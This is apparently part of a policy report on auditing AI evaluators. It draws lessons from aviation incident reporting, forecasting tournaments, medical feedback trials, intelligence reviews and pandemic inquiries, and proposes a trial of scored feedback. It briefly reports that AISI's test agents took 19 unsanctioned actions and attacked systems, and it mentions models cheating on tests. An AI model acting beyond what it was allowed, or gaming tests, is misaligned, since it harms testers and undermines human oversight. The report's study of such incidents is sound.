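In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the person reported the violation within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

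Critics object that such schemes shield negligence. This one does let some careless pilots escape a penalty, though the five-year rule stops them from doing so repeatedly. The scheme's value depends on how many mistakes the regulator would discover without it. If it would discover only two in every hundred, giving up those two penalties to learn about thirty mistakes is worthwhile, but it has much less to gain if it would discover eighty.

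AI testing is probably closer to the first case. AISI took three days to notice its agents' attacks in July, so other laboratories may have missed similar events. But a reporting scheme would not reveal how common such events are, because people choose what to report.

### Pressures on AI evaluators

A developer's control over access can raise an evaluator's warning threshold. Suppose an evaluator would suffer nine units of blame for a miss and one for a false alarm, so it warns when the chance of serious harm is above 10%. If a false alarm would also lose it access to the developer's next model, which it considers as bad as five more units of blame, the threshold rises to 6/15, or 40%. The evaluator would then not warn of a 30% chance of serious harm.

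Vague wording lets advisers avoid blame for both missed threats and false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers give a hypothetical estimate that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its policy but that sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation are possible. The analysts could claim success whatever happened. An AI evaluator could do the same by writing that a model's risk "remains low but could rise quickly".

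Evaluators may also leave probabilities out of a report because they don't know them, and an outsider can't easily tell this from fear of blame. An auditor could ask several staff members for confidential estimates. If they readily give similar numbers, ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the omission.

The first evaluator to publish a scored record of its predictions exposes its mistakes while its rivals' stay hidden. Tetlock and Mellers see the same risk for intelligence agencies, which might also find that prediction markets outperform them. Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring a prediction log from every evaluator they fund or hire.

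Disclosing incidents creates a similar problem. AISI published its agents' 19 unsanctioned actions, admitted that it had been slow to revisit an old judgement, and began checking its past tests. Any more cases it finds will make its record look worse than an institute's that never checked. If ministers punished AISI for those cases, other institutes would have a reason not to check their own past tests. We cannot tell from the public record whether blame has already changed what any AI evaluator reports, but the incentives are clear enough to plan for.

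### Comparing the remedies

Publishing scores for an institute but not for its individual staff gives analysts less reason to hedge. It is also fairer, because one analyst may have only a dozen settled forecasts a year, which is a small sample. Tetlock and Mellers add that judging teams makes people less likely to hoard information. But the institute's directors still face the blame and approve the final wording, so institute-level scores encourage honesty among colleagues more than honesty towards ministers.

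Delayed publication helps the directors more. If an auditor publishes scores every two years, each false alarm appears among many other results, and politicians are less likely to react to it alone. But a government may rely on a poor evaluator in the meantime, though the auditor could show the government interim scores in confidence. Delay is unsuitable for incident reports, because other testers need to hear about a dangerous setup within days.

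Crediting logged dissent protects people who disagree with their colleagues and turn out to be right. The auditor must score all of a dissenter's forecasts, or the scheme will reward anyone who always predicts disaster. Suppose a group gives each of twenty models a 10% chance of causing harm, one member says 60% every time, and two models cause harm. The dissenter was closer on both harmful models but has a worse Brier score across all twenty, 0.34 compared with 0.09 for the group.

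The best way to stop people from hiding incidents is to separate learning from discipline. A body with no power to punish could collect confidential reports from AI testers, under rules that exclude falsified logs, deliberate breaches and repeated carelessness. Testers should still be able to tell people when an agent has attacked their systems. American law offers a precedent for handling lawsuits. In damages claims, courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents, but they can hear evidence about the underlying facts.

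Voluntary reports cannot fully replace courts and inquiries. Imperiale and Vanclay, who studied more than 1,100 pages of L'Aquila court documents, think disaster trials can help institutions learn. Those documents include Bertolaso's phone call about reassuring the public, which he had little reason to report himself.

None of these remedies stops a developer from dropping an evaluator after a false alarm. A contract that guarantees access to the developer's next several models would reduce the evaluator's fear of being dropped, especially if the developer had to pay to end the contract early.

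## Whether audits improve later advice

An audit can measure an institute's accuracy without improving it. To find out whether audits improve advice, researchers have to compare an audited institute's later work with what it would have produced without the audit, which few have managed.

### What counts as improvement

The most direct evidence that an audit improved later advice would be better scores on comparable questions. But scores also improve when events become easier to predict. Tetlock and Mellers note that weather is much easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St Louis because it varies less there. If an AI institute's Brier score improved in the year after an audit, its staff might have learned something, or criminals might have been less active that year, making its questions easier. Comparing the institute with others who answered the same questions helps to separate these explanations.

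Better decisions matter more to the public than better advice, but good advice doesn't guarantee them. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes an American intelligence estimate from October 1990 that correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. The estimate had little effect on policy because senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia.

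New procedures, such as a checklist or a training course, are the weakest evidence of improvement, but institutions often report them because they are the easiest to count. The table ranks the available evidence by how well it isolates the effect of an audit, starting with the best.

| Evidence | What researchers compared | Main limit for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of feedback in health care | Clinicians who did and did not receive feedback, chosen at random | The feedback is about meeting known standards, not forecasting |
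| Forecasting tournaments | Randomly assigned training and teamwork | Everyone saw their scores, so the effect of scoring is unclear |
| Studies of debriefs | Performance with and without a debrief, not always at random | Mostly training exercises |
| Forecast errors before and after a review | One institution at different times | The world changed as well |
| Recommendations carried out | Promises and actions | New procedures may not improve accuracy |

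### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments while competing in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence research. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

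The scores below are for second-year forecasts made midway through questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use the doubled Brier scale.

| Group | Score | Improvement on untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.39 | |
| Individuals, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
| Teams, no training | 0.32 | 18% |
| Teams, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.19 | 51% |

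The researchers chose the superforecasters for their first-year scores, so the last row is not a fair test of elite teams. It does show that a track record can identify people who will forecast well the following year. These forecasters did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if their first-year scores had been mostly luck.

A small institute would struggle to copy this, because the top 2% of 100 technical staff is two people. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* describes a smaller search by Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues, who followed 314 people for nine months and found two superforecasters.

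*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 12% in each of four years. But all the forecasters, trained or not, could see their own scores and rank, so the experiment does not show what effect seeing them had.

The closest thing to a test of whether scoring improves forecasts compares newcomers with people who had already spent a year making scored forecasts. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39 (lower scores are better). In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. A year of practice with visible scores therefore gave no measurable advantage on its own, which suggests that publishing scores may not be enough. However, people chose whether to return, so the veterans may have differed from the newcomers in other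 ways.

Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Forecasts based on similar past events were more accurate, but forecasts whose explanations mentioned a post-mortem were much less accurate. The researchers think this is because people usually do post-mortems after bad forecasts. Anyone who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that reviewing mistakes makes forecasters worse.

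An AI institute's short-term forecasts, such as whether outsiders will defeat a safeguard within a month, resemble the tournament's questions, but its most important advice often does not. Steven Rieber, who managed the tournament, told Popular Science that policymakers care about some statements too vague to score, such as an official expectation that "friction will grow" around Taiwan. The experiments provide little evidence on whether an hour of training would improve judgements like that, or estimates of a once-in-a-century disaster.

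### Feedback to doctors

Health researchers have tested feedback far more often than intelligence researchers have. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026 with evidence up to June 2020, covers 292 randomised trials. In a typical trial, researchers measured how often doctors followed good practice in prescribing or ordering tests, then told some of them how they compared with a target or their colleagues.

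Feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the outcomes did not improve. A clinic that followed a guideline in 60% of cases might therefore reach 63% to 66%. Many trials combined feedback with education or reminders, and effects tended to be larger in trials that added more of these.

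The reviewers found that feedback tended to work better when it

- covered an important task that people were doing badly;
- compared them with top performers rather than the average;
- came from a respected colleague they already knew;
- combined conversation with written results; and
- included a specific plan for improvement.

Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways, so they are less certain than the overall effect. In the same comparisons, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, which surprised the reviewers.

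Feedback on an individual's work had larger effects than feedback on a team's. An AI institute could publish only its overall score, to reduce the pressure on staff to hedge, and still give each forecaster a private score.

Doctors have an easier lesson to learn than forecasters. A doctor can be told that an antibiotic prescription was unnecessary and stop writing such prescriptions, but an evaluator may need dozens of outcomes to discover a bias. The 6.2-point gain also can't be converted into an expected change in Brier score.

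### Debriefs

In a debrief, or after-action review, people discuss a specific event, compare what they expected with what happened, and decide what to do differently. The US Army has used debriefs for decades. In a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants, those who debriefed performed an average of 0.67 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. This means an average performer with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one.

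This looks like a much larger effect than feedback had on doctors, but the two effects were measured differently, and debriefs take place under easier conditions. A team that has just finished a simulated rescue can watch a video of it within minutes and try again the same day. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), which summarises later research for child welfare agencies, notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* describes research on lasting effects as meagre.

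QIC-WD also reports that debriefs work better when participants have an objective record, such as a video, rather than just their memory. For AI evaluators, the equivalent is a test log. A debrief soon after a botched test is likely to help evaluators run the next one better, but it is less likely to improve a forecast whose outcome they will learn in two years, when half the team may have left.

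The studies in the meta-analysis also covered only reviews meant for learning, not those mainly for judging performance. Their results therefore don't apply to an audit that decides whether an institute keeps its funding.

### American intelligence after Iraq

After the failures over 11 September and Iraq, Congress required American intelligence agencies to adopt common standards for analysis. *ICD 203*, the ODNI directive that sets these standards, requires every agency to evaluate its reports against them and use the results to improve training.

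The evaluations are well designed in some respects. Riehle explains that a group within ODNI grades a random sample of reports each year, and that two graders work separately before agreeing on a score. But the group normally leaves out the standard on accuracy because it is hard to judge. The scores therefore measure whether analysts described their sources, explained their uncertainty and considered alternatives, but not whether they were right.

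On those measures, reports seem to have improved. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that its reports were steadily getting closer to the standards. But graders often disagree, which makes the improvement less certain. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two controlled experiments that found practical obstacles to applying the standards reliably, and *Better together* concludes that reliable grading requires people to work together.

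Two reviews offer only weak evidence that accuracy also improved, because the reviewers chose different judgements and may have marked them differently. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, reviewed the agencies' history after the Iraq war began and found that they had called events correctly about three times in four. In a 2016 evaluation that Riehle cites, 87% of the agencies' judgements about the future "tested accurate". That evaluation also classed 45% of judgements as unclear, and the accuracy figure for naval intelligence was only about 56%.

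Stastny and Lehner compared a prediction market with reports from 2012 to 2014, after the standards took effect. Those reports often left readers unsure what the forecast was. Nobody has scored a comparable set from before the reforms, so it remains unknown whether the standards made estimates more accurate.

An earlier case suggests that identifying a bias may not correct it. Abbot Smith's review had faulted his office for not expecting the Soviet bloc to change. Four years later, in September 1962, the office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because this would depart from its past behaviour, when the missiles were already arriving. One error can't prove that Smith's review had no effect, but the review did not prevent this serious mistake.

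Good practices also tend to disappear when the people who introduced them leave. Riehle revived an evaluation programme for military counterintelligence analysts in 2011, and it lapsed soon after he left. Marchio argues in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that many of the reforms after Iraq originated in the 1970s, and that agencies had to rediscover them because the originals had died out.

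### The Canadian programme

The Canadian researchers scored the accuracy of analysts' forecasts directly, but their results do not show that scoring improved accuracy, because they had no comparison group of analysts whose forecasts went unscored. Mandel and Irwin recommend tracking accuracy to help organisations learn. This is a reasonable proposal, but their studies were not designed to test it.

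The programme did find that the analysts were underconfident, a fault they could correct. A convincing test would be to tell them about it and check whether their next few hundred forecasts moved closer to 0% and 100% without losing accuracy, but the published results don't include one. The detailed record from Alan Barnes's division ends in December 2011, and it is unclear whether later managers kept scoring forecasts.

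### Economic forecasters

What happens after a review is easier to see in economic forecasting, because forecasters publish similar forecasts every year and the outcomes are public.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010 and regularly publishes evaluations of its errors. These evaluations repeatedly showed that productivity growth had not recovered as the OBR had forecast. It kept forecasting a recovery until November 2017, when it cut its forecast of annual productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In November 2025 it cut the forecast again, by 0.3 percentage points, to 1%.

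The OBR therefore found the problem in its evaluations years before its forecasters fully acted on it. The delay may have been partly reasonable, because after a few bad years nobody could tell whether the recovery was late or would never come, and an institution that changed its model after every error would do worse.

In 2014, the IMF's evaluation office warned about optimistic forecasts for the largest borrowers. In 2019, IMF staff reported that growth forecasts in lending programmes from 2011 to 2017 had often been too high. Many of those forecasts came before the warning, so it is hard to tell from them whether the warning had an effect. But the optimism may have causes that an audit can't remove, since a pessimistic forecast makes a loan harder to justify.

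After Ben Bernanke's 2024 review, the Bank of England began publishing alternative scenarios, and since November 2025 each of its rate-setters has published an explanation of their vote. The Bank forecasts inflation up to three years ahead, so nobody will be able to judge for several years whether its longer forecasts have improved. Even then, a calmer economy could explain smaller errors, so a fair comparison would include other forecasters over the same period.

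### What happens to inquiry recommendations

Public inquiries usually aim to change policy and procedures, so the first thing to check is whether governments did what they had promised. In Britain, nobody checked consistently. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six.

In 2024, a House of Lords committee found that governments often accepted inquiries' recommendations and then failed to carry them out. It proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor implementation. For example, an earlier Lords committee had made 33 recommendations about inquiries in 2014. The government accepted 19, but much of what it accepted was still undone ten years later.

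Follow-up fails partly because an inquiry ends when it delivers its final report. Its staff leave, and the chair has no power to demand progress. Ministers change jobs, departments reorganise, and a recommendation to "improve co-ordination" gives no one a clear task or deadline. In 2025 the government promised a public online record of inquiry recommendations made since 2024, which should at least make it easier to see which accepted recommendations have not been carried out.

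On its own, the share of recommendations carried out is a poor measure of success. A government can complete forty easy recommendations and ignore the two that matter, and some recommendations are wrong.

### Did the lessons of 2009 survive until 2020?

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 led to several reviews, and Covid-19 tested their results a decade later.

Some of the preparations worked. British research funders had paid for several studies to be designed, approved and held until the next pandemic. Researchers activated them in early 2020 and quickly began collecting patient data.

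Institutions acted on other lessons late, or in ways that did not suit the next crisis. In 2011 the World Health Organization's reviewers recommended a $100 million emergency fund, but governments created one only in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The reviewers also found that the WHO lacked a measure of severity. The WHO did not publish one until 2017, and had designed it for influenza, but a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

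Britain tested its plans again in October 2016 with Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. Officials concluded that the country's preparations were insufficient. By June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. It had moved staff from pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Critics attacked the French government for buying far too much vaccine in 2009. Its stock of surgical masks then fell from about a billion to around 117 million by early 2020. The criticism may have made later ministers reluctant to pay for preparations, but officials had also changed the rules on who should stockpile masks and had discarded old ones.

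South Korea did better with a more recent lesson. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country created a procedure for approving tests quickly in an emergency, which it used to approve its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. These cases suggest that a lesson lasts longer when it is turned into a law, a contract or a funded team than when it is only written in a plan, though a handful of examples can't establish this.

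### How audits can fail or do harm

Slow feedback is the most common problem. In 1951 British intelligence officials reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions since 1947. According to Riehle, they classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect, and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". An analyst who waits four years for a result may have forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast.

The delay does more harm in AI. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every four months, METR's estimate for recent years, an audit published two years after a test will describe agents whose time horizon was one sixty-fourth of the current one. Lessons about particular abilities would be out of date, and an institute that applied them literally could become less accurate. For example, if evaluators had consistently underestimated progress in 2024 and then corrected for it, they would overestimate progress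 once it slowed.

Lessons about method should last longer than findings about what particular models can do, because an evaluator who learns to start from base rates, or to set an expiry date on every judgement, can do so with any model. An auditor should therefore separate findings about how the institute works from findings about particular models, and set an expiry date on the latter.

Reviewers can also lead an institution to focus too much on its last failure. If an AI model helped someone carry out a cyberattack, an inquiry might recommend ten new cyber tests. Testers with a fixed budget would have to drop other tests, perhaps including one that would have caught the next danger. Before adopting a recommendation, an institute could check how it would have changed a random sample of earlier evaluations, including successful ones.

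Compliance paperwork also takes up staff time, and Riehle cites a warning that tired or bored graders may tick boxes for superficial signs of quality. Suppose an institute spends 5% of its staff time on prediction logs and audits. That may be time well spent if it produces forecasts that ministers use, but the time is wasted if it produces only evidence that staff completed the forms.

### A trial of scored feedback

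A group of AI institutes could test whether scored feedback improves forecasts. For six months, every participating team would forecast the same set of about 60 questions that settle quickly, such as whether outsiders will defeat a new model's safeguards within 30 days, or how often the model will cheat on a set of tests. An independent statistician would then randomly choose half the teams to receive scored feedback, while the others continued as before. After another six months, all the teams would answer a fresh set of questions, and the statistician would compare the two groups' Brier scores.

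The feedback should follow the Cochrane findings. Each team would see its calibration and discrimination beside those of the best teams, discuss them with a respected colleague, and agree on one or two changes. Comparison teams could calculate their own scores from public outcomes, so the trial would test organised feedback against whatever teams already do. The comparison teams would receive the same feedback after the trial.

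The main difficulty is finding enough teams. Suppose their scores average 0.18 on the ordinary Brier scale, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and earlier scores explain half the variation in later ones. A trial with 20 teams would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% improvement. Detecting a 10% improvement, which is closer to the effect of training in the tournaments, would take about 44 teams. With four people per team, that is 176 forecasters, so several institutes would have to take part.

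A pilot could be much smaller. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two tournaments held for trainee public health specialists in England during the Covid-19 pandemic. The organisers invited 17 people, asked nine questions in the first tournament and eight in the second, and graded the answers with Brier scores. A pilot of that size is too small to measure an effect, but organisers could use it to find confusing questions and learn how much time people need.

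The statistician should also count misses and false alarms at a fixed warning threshold, to check whether the feedback merely makes teams more cautious. Teams should have to answer every question so they can't skip the hard ones.

To see whether the lessons carry over, the organisers could, for example, give teams their scores for cybersecurity forecasts but withhold their scores for forecasts about biological safeguards. If the teams improved on both, that would give some reason to hope that practice on common events also helps with rare ones. If they improved only on cybersecurity, an institute should not expect good scores on routine questions to make its warnings about disasters more accurate.
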